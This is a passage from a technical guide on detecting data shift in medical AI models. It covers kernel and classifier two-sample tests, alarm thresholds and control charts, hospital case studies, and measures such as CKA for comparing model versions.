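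Software can also differ in how it estimates MMD. The biased estimate includes the similarity of each case with itself, which makes it larger, especially in small windows. The unbiased estimate omits these pairs and can be slightly negative. The labels aren't always reliable. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), for example, prints the biased formula and calls it unbiased. The permutation test works with either estimate, because the random splits have the same bias as the real one. But if the number of patients varies from month to month, a chart of the raw biased values can show changes caused only by that variation.

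The test's computation grows with the square of the number of patients. Two windows of 2,000 patients give about 8 million pairs, and the test has to add up their similarities again for each random split. *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas, 2022) introduces a modified statistic that avoids the repeated splits. It is much faster for large windows but slightly less likely to detect a real shift.

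### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier turns the same problem into a prediction task. The analyst labels reference cases 0 and new cases 1, trains a classifier on half of the patients and tests it on the other half. If the two windows come from the same distribution, the AUROC on the held-out half is close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. A clearly higher value shows a shift. Statisticians call this the classifier two-sample test, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2017) is the standard modern account.

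The result depends on the kind of classifier. A linear one, such as logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the features. In the fixed-mean version, every such sum is distributed symmetrically around zero in both periods, so the linear classifier's AUROC is exactly 0.5. A classifier that also uses the squares of the features would do better than chance. In the moving-mean version, the linear classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.71.

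analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* reports a study of large pathology encoders in which classifiers identified the hospital a tissue sample came from with 88 to 98% accuracy. Laboratories prepare, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and the embeddings retain these differences. A comparison between two hospitals will therefore nearly always show a shift, whether or not it matters for the diagnosis. Once the classifier separates the windows perfectly, further changes can't raise the AUROC.

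Domain classifiers can also be very sensitive to smaller changes. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a study of eye photographs from diabetes screening in which Koch and colleagues (2024) altered the mix of patients by sex, ethnicity, other illnesses and image quality. Domain classifiers detected these changes more often than either MMD with a learned kernel or tests on the model's outputs.

### Black-box shift detection

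Black-box shift detection tests the model's outputs instead of its embeddings, so it also works for a vendor's product that returns only scores. *Exploring Methods to Assess Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts in Medical Imaging* (Hinke, 2025) traces the method to Lipton and colleagues (2018), who designed it for prevalence shift. One form compares how often the model makes each diagnosis. Another compares the predicted probabilities, usually with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible probability, the analyst finds the share of patients in each window whose prediction is at or below it. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

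The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Under pure prevalence shift, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, and

alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the model flags 17% of patients when 10% are sick and 24% when 20% are sick. We can therefore calculate the prevalence from the alert rate, as long as the model flags sick and well patients at different rates. Lipton and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true diagnoses, be invertible.

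Black-box shift detection can miss a change in the features that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In both versions of the two-feature example, the scores have the same distribution in both periods, so the method does not detect the change, however many patients it covers.

| Measure | Moving-mean version | Fixed-mean version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means (MMD with a linear kernel) | 0.85 | 0 |
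| Mahalanobis distance between means | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance, averaged over the features | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Squared MMD, kernel (x·y)² | 2.88 | 0.72 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| AUROC of a linear domain classifier | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Largest gap between score distributions | 0 | 0 |

These are exact values for the two distributions. Real windows add sampling noise, which sets how small a difference a test can detect.

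In published comparisons, tests on outputs have often done well. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a 2019 study outside medicine, by Rabanser and colleagues, in which these tests performed best. In chest X-rays, Kore and colleagues (2024) found that a test on outputs was nearly as sensitive as one that combined outputs with an autoencoder's embeddings. But Roschewitz and colleagues found outputs poor at revealing a change of mammography scanner. The kind of shift helps explain this disagreement. A change in who is sick should change the scores of any useful model, whereas a change of scanner affects them only if the model responds to it.

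Using 44 tissue samples, each scanned on five devices, Hinke similarly concluded that tests tied to the diagnostic model are best treated as rough indicators of lost performance, while MMD on general-purpose embeddings can detect differences irrelevant to the diagnosis.

### Four measures on the same tissue images

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* applies four of these measures to one set of embeddings. The model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on pathology images paired with text and represents each image as 512 numbers. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same scanner, and the new images came from two hospitals with other scanners. For each new hospital, the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images and divided each batch's shift by the average shift of batches drawn from the reference itself.

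| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times the baseline | about 25 times the baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| AUROC of the domain classifier | about twice | about twice |
| Change in the model's AUROC for tumours | −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

All four measures detected a shift at both hospitals, but only one hospital lost accuracy, and the Mahalanobis distance was larger at the other. The multiples can't be compared between measures, because a domain classifier's AUROC starts at about 0.5 and can at most double. The baseline batches were also part of the reference they were compared with, which makes their shift unusually small and the multiples unusually large.

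### A health-record model moved from Boston to Chicago

Comparing health records has an added difficulty because hospitals differ in what they record as well as in whom they treat. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a network on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, and moved it to the University of Chicago. The network is built like a language model and has a billion weights. It receives a hospital stay as a sequence of codes for test results, drugs, transfers and other events, and learns to predict the next code. The embedding is the network's internal state after it has processed the first 24 hours of the stay.

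The comparison of patients used an isolation forest, a method from 2008 that scores how unusual each case is. Each tree in the forest splits the cases at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, and repeats this until every case is alone. Unusual cases need fewer splits. With 100 trees built on the Boston training data, the forest flagged 7,811 of 90,240 Boston test stays (8.7%) and 26,074 of 53,991 Chicago test stays (48.3%).

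This method checks single cases and is not a two-sample test, although the two percentages clearly differ. It flags only patients who would have been rare in Boston. If every Chicago patient resembled one common type of Boston patient, the share flagged could fall below 8.7% despite a very large shift.

The Chicago patients don't seem to have been much sicker than the Boston patients. Almost the same share were in intensive care within 24 hours (14.4%, against 14.5% in Boston), and 2.7% died in hospital, against 2.2%. But their first-day records averaged 405 codes, against 97 in Boston. In Boston, long records mostly belonged to intensive-care patients. Flagged stays there averaged 467 codes and the others 62, and 87% of flagged patients were in intensive care within a day. Much of the shift may therefore reflect fuller records in Chicago rather than different patients. The data also come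 from different periods, since Boston's end in 2019 and Chicago's begin in March 2020, with the pandemic.

The predictions did get worse. Burkhart and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the Boston embeddings for each of four outcomes and applied it unchanged in Chicago:

| AUROC | Boston, all | Chicago, not flagged | Chicago, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.856 | 0.874 |
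| Long stay | 0.783 | 0.652 | 0.651 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Ventilator after the first day | 0.853 | 0.615 | 0.610 |

The overall shift in the embeddings correctly indicated that the model would predict poorly for the new patients, but the flags on individual patients did not identify whose predictions would be worse. Predictions were about as poor for patients whose embeddings were typical of Boston patients as for flagged patients, and deaths were slightly easier to predict in the flagged group.

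The size of the loss also varied among the four outcomes, though the embeddings were the same for all of them. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death is recorded in much the same way everywhere, while admission to intensive care depends on local policy and free beds. Comparing embeddings can't reveal such differences, because the comparison doesn't include outcomes.

### Why a two-dimensional plot is not evidence of a shift

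Papers often illustrate a shift with a plot in which each patient is a dot and the colours show the hospital or period. The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, place patients with similar embeddings close together. Both work mainly from each patient's nearest neighbours, and two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between embeddings with hundreds of features. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore have no fixed meaning. They can change with the random start and with the number of neighbours the method is set to consider, and some settings produce clusters from pure noise.

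The fixed-mean version shows one way a plot can hide a change. Both methods rescale distances around each patient according to how crowded the area is, so dense and sparse regions look similar and a change in spread tends to disappear from the plot.

A plot can also hide small differences in many features. Suppose an embedding has 1,024 uncorrelated, normally distributed features, and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. Given enough training cases, a linear domain classifier can combine these shifts to reach an AUROC of about 0.99. But the average squared distance between an old and a new patient is only 0.5% greater than between two old ones, so a patient's nearest neighbours still come from both windows and the dots would look well mixed.

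BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, shows t-SNE plots of two pathology encoders' embeddings of the same tissue images. The dots for Phikon-v2 group by hospital, while those for Virchow2 group mainly into tumour and normal tissue, and secondarily by hospital. The hospital seems to affect Virchow2's embeddings less, but classifiers in the same research identified the hospital with at least 88% accuracy, so Virchow2's plot could easily lead readers to underestimate the hospital's effect.

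A plot can still help staff choose which cases to look at. The test for a shift should use the original embeddings, because neither t-SNE nor UMAP provides an error rate, and an analyst who tries several settings can pick the one with the clearest separation.

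## Setting alarm thresholds and running the check over time

The distance between two windows is never zero, even when nothing has changed, because the windows contain different patients. To set an alarm threshold, staff must estimate how large the distance usually is by chance and decide how large a change must be before it matters.

### The noise floor

The reference window contains enough information to measure the chance differences. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, describe a procedure that works with any distance. For a reference window of 2,000 patients and monitoring windows of 200, it goes as follows:

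1. Draw 200 reference patients at random and set them aside.
2. Measure the distance between their embeddings and those of the other 1,800.
3. Put them back and repeat, for example 1,000 times.
4. Use the value that only 5% of these distances exceed as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

The average of the 1,000 distances is the noise floor, and staff can express each new distance as a multiple of it. In the moving-mean version of the two-feature example, the noise floor for the distance between means is about 0.11, so the real shift of 0.85 is about eight times the floor.

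The 200 patients should be set aside, because if they also stay in the comparison group, the distances come out too small and the threshold too low. The pathology comparison with multiples of up to 270 had this fault.

Random draws mix patients from the whole reference period, so they differ only by chance. Real weeks also differ because of holidays, staff rotas and outbreaks, so a noise floor from random draws is too low. Merkow and colleagues therefore cut blocks of consecutive days out of the reference period and measure the distance between each block and the rest. This captures ordinary variation but needs a long reference period, and theirs lasted three months, which is only enough for three separate 30-day blocks.

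### Why p-values shrink in a large hospital

A p-value depends on the number of patients as well as on the size of the shift. For two features and a very large reference window, an observed Mahalanobis distance D between the averages gives

p = exp(−nD²/2)

where n is the number of new patients. A distance of 0.05 is trivial for most purposes, since a linear domain classifier would reach an AUROC of only 0.51. It still becomes highly significant in a large enough window:

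| New patients | p-value for D = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 |

A threshold set as a multiple of the noise floor has the same weakness, because the floor also falls as the windows include more patients. With ten times as many patients in both windows, the floor in the example drops to 0.034, and the same shift of 0.85 is 25 times the floor instead of eight.

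A hospital can guard against this by raising an alarm only if the p-value is below its threshold and the distance is above a minimum that staff have fixed in advance. The minimum should be on a scale that doesn't depend on the number of patients, such as D or the AUROC of a domain classifier. A minimum D of 0.2, for example, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. No single minimum suits every model, but a reasonable starting point is the largest distance between months in which staff measured the model's performance and found it steady.

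If an alarm requires a minimum average change, it can miss a large change in a small group. If a new scanner shifts one feature by a full standard deviation in 5% of patients, the overall average moves by only 0.05 standard deviations. Large hospitals should therefore also run the check separately for each scanner or ward.

### Counting false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of the windows in which nothing has changed. A hospital that runs one test a week therefore gets an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year, and three such hospitals get a combined average of 7.8. A single hospital has only a 7% chance of a year without one.

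A stricter level reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose that a hospital sees 100 patients a week and that the average of one feature rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The standard error of a weekly average is 0.1, so the rise is two standard errors. A one-sided test on each week's average then gives these results:

| Level of the weekly test | False alarms a year, one hospital | False alarms a year, three hospitals | Average wait for a real alarm |
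|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 7.8 | 1.6 weeks |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 weeks |
| 0.096% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7.4 weeks |

The last level is about 0.096%, which is 5% divided by 52 (the Bonferroni correction). It keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year at about 5% for one hospital. A permutation test with 999 random splits can't reach this level because its smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The test needs at least 1,039 splits, or 3,119 if the correction covers three hospitals.

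Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, measured the downside of correction on embeddings of everyday photographs. They fed a network 120 batches of 16 images and, from the 60th batch on, gradually replaced one kind of image, such as animals, with another, such as plants. They compared each batch's average embedding with that of the training images using cosine distance, which measures how much two lists of numbers differ in direction.

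An uncorrected test compared the latest 20 distances with the 20 before them. A sequential method considered every possible starting point for the change, and its threshold rose over time to keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step. Across 15 pairs of image types, the uncorrected test took 12.6 batches on average to detect the change, and the sequential method took 18.1. But on average 31.5% of the uncorrected test's alarms were false, compared with none of the sequential method's. When the images changed all at once, the uncorrected test took about six batches and the sequential method about seven, so the correction added only about one batch of delay.

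### Window length, seasons and slow drift

A longer window includes more patients, so its results are less noisy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, the chest X-ray study by Kore and colleagues, reports that drift detection depends heavily on sample size. In the example with 100 patients a week, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations equals four standard errors over a four-week window. Even after correction for 13 tests a year, a single window has a 91% chance of detecting that rise. But the result arrives only at the end of the four weeks, and if the change begins halfway through, the earlier patients dilute it. Merkow and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared windows of 15, 30 and 45 days. Hospitals with few scans may have to accept the longer delay.

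Many systems shorten the wait by running the test every day on the last 30 days of patients. Consecutive windows then share 29 days of data, so their results are nearly the same and false alarms cluster. Cobb and colleagues note that if the first window raises no false alarm, the chance that the next one does is below the nominal rate. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter than intended and slows detection. Their method simulates streams of patients from the reference window and uses them to set a separate threshold for each early test, until the thresholds level off. This keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level, so staff know the average time between false alarms.

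The noise floor has to fit the season as well. If staff compare each January with the previous one, they should compute the noise floor from winter weeks. A floor based on summer weeks could cause an alarm in every flu season. One based on the whole year could be too high to detect a fault in summer.

A test can miss slow drift if its reference window moves forward with time. Suppose a feature rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week and staff compare each week with the previous four. Those four weeks are on average 2.5 weeks earlier, so the difference is always 0.05 standard deviations, however long the drift continues. After a year, the feature has moved 1.04 standard deviations from the original reference window.

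### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts, which plot a statistic over time and mark the limits of its normal variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) recommends them for medical AI, to separate ordinary fluctuation from variation with a specific cause that staff can look for. Analysts set the limits from reference data (Phase I), then plot new data against them (Phase II).

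A **Hotelling's T²** chart plots T² = nD², where D is the Mahalanobis distance between the average embedding of n new patients and the reference average. PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart* explains that the chart usually has only an upper limit, and that a value above it counts as "out of control". The chart checks individual patients when n = 1, but with larger n it compares averages, so it can't detect the change in the fixed-mean version of the two-feature example.

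**CUSUM.** The cumulative sum chart adds up small deviations that would not cause an alarm individually. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, give the usual formula for upward shifts:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the new score, such as this week's distance, and μ₀ is its average in the reference period. The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds h, commonly four standard deviations. In this made-up example, the scores are in standard deviations above the reference average:

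| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

No score reaches 2, but S passes 4 in week 7. A second sum detects downward shifts by using a minimum instead of the maximum and +k instead of −k. Zamzmi and colleagues give the alarm rule for this sum as S⁻ > h, which can never be true because S⁻ is never positive. The rule should be S⁻ < −h.

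A CUSUM chart recovers much of the detection speed lost to correction. With 100 patients a week, a chart designed to detect a rise of 0.2 standard deviations does so in a little over three weeks on average, while the weekly test with the same false-alarm rate takes 7.4 weeks.

Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested CUSUM in simulations of 60 days with 100 images a day. They tracked how similar each day's embeddings were to the average training embedding. In one test on chest X-rays, they raised the share of other images, such as CT scans, from at most 1% to between 2% and 4% after the first month. CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day of the change. On a chart with limits at three standard deviations, the daily averages only approached the limit, because the normal images diluted the few foreign ones. CUSUM also raised an alarm soon after they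 added 3% to 5% children's X-rays, but it had already raised false alarms before then.

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to the share of mammograms that a model called negative. The chart detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The same chart can track distances between embeddings instead of model outputs.

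CUSUM has to add up deviations from the reference period. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* (2025) applies CUSUM to the MMD between old and new cough recordings, but adds up relative changes from one value to the next. If the MMD jumps and then stays high, only the jump adds to the sum, so a lasting shift may not trigger an alarm.

**Data depth.** T² treats the reference cases as an ellipse-shaped cloud, which embeddings often don't form. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, use data depth instead, a measure of how central a case is. One version, halfspace depth, is easy to picture with two features. Draw every possible line through the new case, count the share of reference cases on each side and take the smallest share found. It is close to one half in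 the middle of the cloud and zero outside it. Their chart then works in three steps:

1. Compute the depth of every reference case and of the new case.
2. Find the share of reference cases that are no deeper than the new one. This is its rank, r.
3. Raise an alarm if r is at most 0.05, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

The chart uses a separate reference set for each predicted class. In the main experiment, a network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 90% accuracy, and the chart checked its 16-number embeddings. Between 30% and 54% of ordinary test images caused an alarm, depending on the version of depth and the size of the reference set. The alarm went off for about 92% of misclassified images, but also for at least 25% of correctly classified ones.

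The choice of reference cases probably explains much of this, because the reference sets contained the training images that the network had classified most confidently. Larger sets included less clear-cut images and gave fewer false alarms, but the chart then missed more of the foreign images. A hospital using this chart should take its reference cases from ordinary local patients and check the false-alarm rate on other patients from the same period.

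### FAMOS: unusual X-rays at one NHS trust

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a T² check on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. Each trust processed its images locally and shared only summary results. The platform processed 898 X-rays at the first trust and 564 at the second. It kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers did not extract the second trust's data in time, so results for the images are available only from the first trust.

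RAD-DINO, the radiology encoder that had trouble with small nodules, produced the embeddings. The researchers used principal component analysis to replace the embedding features with uncorrelated weighted sums, called components, and kept the 27 that varied more than chance would explain. These accounted for 88% of the variance. This step makes T² easier to compute, but it may discard a component that varies little among patients yet matters to a diagnostic model.

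To set the threshold, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples with replacement from the 898 images and found the 90th percentile of the images' T² values in each sample. The threshold was the 95th percentile of these 1,000 results, 53.3. If the components had been normally distributed, only about two of the 898 images would have exceeded it, but 78 did, so a threshold from the standard formula would have been unreliable.

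The number 78 says little about the quality of the images. The threshold lies just above the 90th percentile of the same 898 images, so it flags slightly fewer than 10% of them by design. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality issues, but their breakdown covers 66 images rather than 78:

| Issue (an image can have more than one) | Images out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Poor positioning of the patient | 43 |
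| Implant or medical device | 16 |
| Image artefact | 12 |

An implant may affect a model, but it isn't a fault in the image. Without a similar review of unflagged images, we also can't tell how much more common these issues were among the flagged ones.

FAMOS set and tested its threshold on the same images, so this part of the study shows that the method can find unusual images, but not that it can detect a change over time. To detect a change, a hospital could fix the threshold using a reference window and count how many new images exceed it. If 8.7% of images normally exceed the threshold, a window of 200 would contain about 17 such images, and a count of 30 or more would be over three standard deviations above the expected number.

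The researchers also ran CUSUM charts on the outputs of two commercial products, with an upper and a lower chart for each finding and a false-alarm probability of about 5% per chart. Four charts raised alarms, but the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If the products had reported 40 findings between them, for example, 80 charts would have produced about four false alarms on average.

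### MMC+: one score with an uncertainty range

MMC+, the successor to CheXstray, compares the same three kinds of data: stored details, embeddings and the model's outputs. The embeddings come from MedImageInsight, a large encoder trained on many kinds of medical image. Merkow and colleagues introduced MMC+ in 2024 and later rewrote the paper, adding a rule for the alarm threshold. The revised method works as follows:

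1. Draw two random groups, U and V, from the reference window, each as large as the new window W.
2. Compute the distance between U and W and subtract the distance between U and V.
3. Repeat with new random groups. The average is the estimated shift, and three standard deviations on either side give its uncertainty range.
4. Put the shift on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation of the shifts for windows within the reference period.
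5. Average the results for the three kinds of data, with equal weights.

The check uses the Wasserstein distance for embeddings, outputs and other continuous values, and the Hellinger distance for categories such as the scanner model. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of each category's share and still works when a new scanner model appears. Step 2 is especially important for embeddings, because the Wasserstein distance over 1,024 features can be large in small samples even when nothing has changed.

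The alarm threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. To keep the probability of a false alarm in one window at or below p, the threshold must be at least √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.01 this is 9.95, which Merkow and colleagues round to 10. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold of about 2.3 would be enough, so the rule may greatly reduce sensitivity. The guarantee also depends on an accurate standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from three months of data.

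The test used 90,581 chest X-ray studies from 60,062 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. All three parts of the score rose together in mid-March 2020, just after the state declared an emergency, and stayed high. Merkow and colleagues also tracked p-values from an MMD test, which regularly fell below 0.05 even without a substantial shift, whereas MMC+ rose only for major ones. This comparison somewhat favors MMC+, because a 5% threshold without correction produces frequent false alarms. The pandemic was also such a large change that the test provides little evidence of how well MMC+ detects small ones.

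The uncertainty range helped the researchers interpret scores from separate parts of the hospital. In the emergency room, the score rose at the start of the pandemic and stayed high. In an outpatient operating room, the range widened because fewer scans were taken, and then scans stopped for 50 days. When they resumed, the score showed no lasting shift. Without the range, the shortage of scans could have looked like a change in the images.

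### A detector for each hospital

When several hospitals use the same model, a central check on their pooled data can miss a fault at one of them. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, gave each hospital its own detector. The detectors compared the model's predicted probabilities, rather than its embeddings, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. Four collections of breast MRI scans stood in for the hospitals, and the researchers added artificial shifts.

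| Reference for the comparison | Shifted batches detected | Unshifted batches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Central check on pooled data | 55% | 7% |
| Each hospital's own earlier cases | 86% | 14% |
| Cases from all hospitals | 90% | 35% |
| Each hospital's first batch in use | 66% | 20% |
| All hospitals' cases, gradually replaced by local ones | 82% | 21% |

Local references worked best overall, but their false-alarm rate was 14%, double that of the central check and far above the nominal 5%. Small reference sets may be partly responsible, since two of the hospitals had only 11 and 14 reference cases. Local references also use four detectors instead of one. With weekly batches and no real change, the four detectors together would raise about 28 false alarms a year, compared with about four for the central check.

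The scheme with a gradually changing reference suits a hospital that has no earlier cases of its own. It updates the reference only when the test finds no shift. This keeps sudden changes out of the reference, but slow ones can still enter it.

Rafael-Palou and colleagues also compute the share of hospitals whose detectors raise an alarm at the same time. A high share suggests a common cause, such as a software update. If four independent detectors each had a 5% weekly false-alarm rate, they would raise an average of 10.4 false alarms a year in total, but two or more would raise one in the same week only about 0.7 times a year. An alarm at a single hospital still needs attention, because a faulty scanner would affect only that hospital's detector.

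## Comparing the same cases across model versions or scanner settings

The distances and alarms described so far compare different patients under one model. A hospital can also compare two embeddings of the same case. When a vendor delivers a retrained model, staff can run a stored set of scans through the old and new versions. When a radiology department plans to use thicker CT slices, staff can process one set of scans at both slice thicknesses and run both copies through the same model.

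Comparing two model versions requires its own measures because their features don't correspond. Training starts from random weights, so feature 7 may respond to lung opacity in the old version and to the edge of the heart in the new one. The embeddings may also differ in length. Even if the lengths match, a domain classifier could easily separate the two versions' embeddings when both versions give every patient the same risk. Suitable measures describe how the cases relate to each other within each version, then compare those relations between versions.

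The most common measure of this kind is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two representations of the same cases arrange those cases. Analysts can easily misapply it to monitoring in two ways:

- **The same inputs to a frozen model.** The embeddings are identical, so CKA is 1 by construction. If staff start from the original scanner files, a value of 1 is consistent with unchanged preprocessing, but it is no evidence about new patients.
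- **Different patients.** CKA between January's and February's patients is undefined, because the formula matches each row of one table with the same row of the other. Software will still return a number if both months have equally many patients, but reordering February's rows changes it. This comparison needs a distance between distributions, such as MMD.

### Cosine drift

If u and v are the two embeddings of one case, the cosine drift is

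drift = 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u·v is the same product as in the linear kernel and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The drift is 0 if both embeddings point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Analysts usually average it over all cases.

Cosine drift works well for comparing two versions of a scan in a frozen model, because each feature keeps its meaning. It ignores the length of the embedding, so doubling an embedding gives a drift of 0 even though the doubling can change the prediction. Between models trained separately, cosine drift mostly reflects the arbitrary order and direction of the features. When an update continues training from the old weights, cosine drift is less reliable than in a frozen model but more reliable than between separately trained models.

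### Centered kernel alignment

The usual version, linear CKA, takes four steps:

1. Run the same n cases through both versions. Put the embeddings in the rows of two tables, X and Y, in the same order. The tables can have different numbers of columns.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry for cases i and j is the product of their embeddings, which is large and positive if both differ from the average in the same way.
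4. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the square root of (sum of squared entries of K) × (sum of squared entries of L).

The result is the cosine similarity between the two tables of case-to-case products. With many cases it is quicker to compute the same value as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

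Rotating all the embeddings together changes cosine drift but not CKA. Suppose three patients have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in the old version, and the new version rotates each by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Each patient's old and new embeddings are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 and the drift is 1. But the product for the first and second patients is 0 in both versions, and the product for either of them with the third is −1 in both. K and L are identical, so CKA is 1. If the new head's weights are rotated in the same way, the predictions don't change either. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected data, proves that neither rotation nor a uniform change of scale affects CKA.

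A constant offset doesn't affect CKA either. Suppose two sites process the same scans with different software, and one site's software adds 1 to the scanner-mark feature of every embedding. Step 2 subtracts the offset along with the average, so CKA is 1. But a frozen head with weight 1 on that feature still adds 1 to every score, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 40%. When the model is frozen, staff should therefore also compare the raw embeddings and the predictions.

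### Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap

The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of embeddings remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. The analyst subtracts the column averages as before, divides X and Y by ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖, and finds the rotation or reflection R that makes ‖X − YR‖ as small as possible. If the tables have different numbers of columns, columns of zeros make up the difference. A standard matrix routine, the singular value decomposition of YᵀX, provides R and a set of singular values with sum s. The distance is then

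D = √(2 − 2s)

It is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.41. Unlike CKA, this method also gives a remaining distance for each patient, so staff can look up the scans whose representations moved most.

Neighbour overlap uses only the nearest cases. For each patient, the analyst lists the k most similar patients in the old version and in the new one, divides the number of patients on both lists by k, and averages the results over all patients. With k = 10, a patient with seven neighbours on both lists scores 0.7. For n patients, two unrelated versions would score about k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,000.

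Neighbour overlap, which needs only distances within each version, can be confused with "mutual nearest neighbours". *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines these as pairs in which each case is among the other's nearest in the opposite set. Finding them requires distances between old and new embeddings, which mean little if the versions were trained separately.

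Neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that if a new version stretches long distances more than short ones but keeps their order, every patient keeps the same neighbours while CKA falls. Linear CKA mostly reflects the broad arrangement of the cases. Replacing the products in step 3 with a Gaussian kernel gives more weight to close cases. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that results with a narrow kernel differed much more from linear CKA than results with a wider one.

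Two equally accurate encoders may not be interchangeable if a hospital uses their embeddings to find similar patients, because the search depends on the local arrangement of the embeddings. *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of two representations of blood counts that both predict an outcome with an AUROC of 0.95. One separates patients with small red cells, a common sign of iron deficiency, from patients whose anaemia comes from inflammation. The other mixes them, so a search for similar patients would return the wrong ones.

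### Weaknesses of CKA and their remedies

**Few cases.** CKA can be high for completely unrelated embeddings. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it approaches 1 even for random numbers when features far outnumber cases. As in the biased estimate of MMD, the cause is each case's product with itself, which here fills the diagonal of K and L. For two unrelated embeddings with d uncorrelated features of equal variance, CKA is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 features this gives:

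| Cases | CKA of unrelated embeddings |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |

Real features are correlated, which usually makes the bias smaller but harder to predict. The remedy is debiased CKA. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of how drugs work, prints the formula in full. Set the diagonals of the products K and L to zero to get K₀ and L₀, then compute

h(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + S(K₀)S(L₀)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(K₀L₀)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

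where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S is the sum of all entries. Debiased CKA is h(K, L)/√(h(K, K) h(L, L)). It is close to 0 for unrelated embeddings and can be slightly negative.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares ordinary and debiased CKA on embeddings from language models. Adding random noise, or shuffling the cases so that they no longer matched, raised the ordinary CKA but not the debiased one. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives another bias, which comes from recording only some of an embedding's features, so it is best to store the whole embedding.

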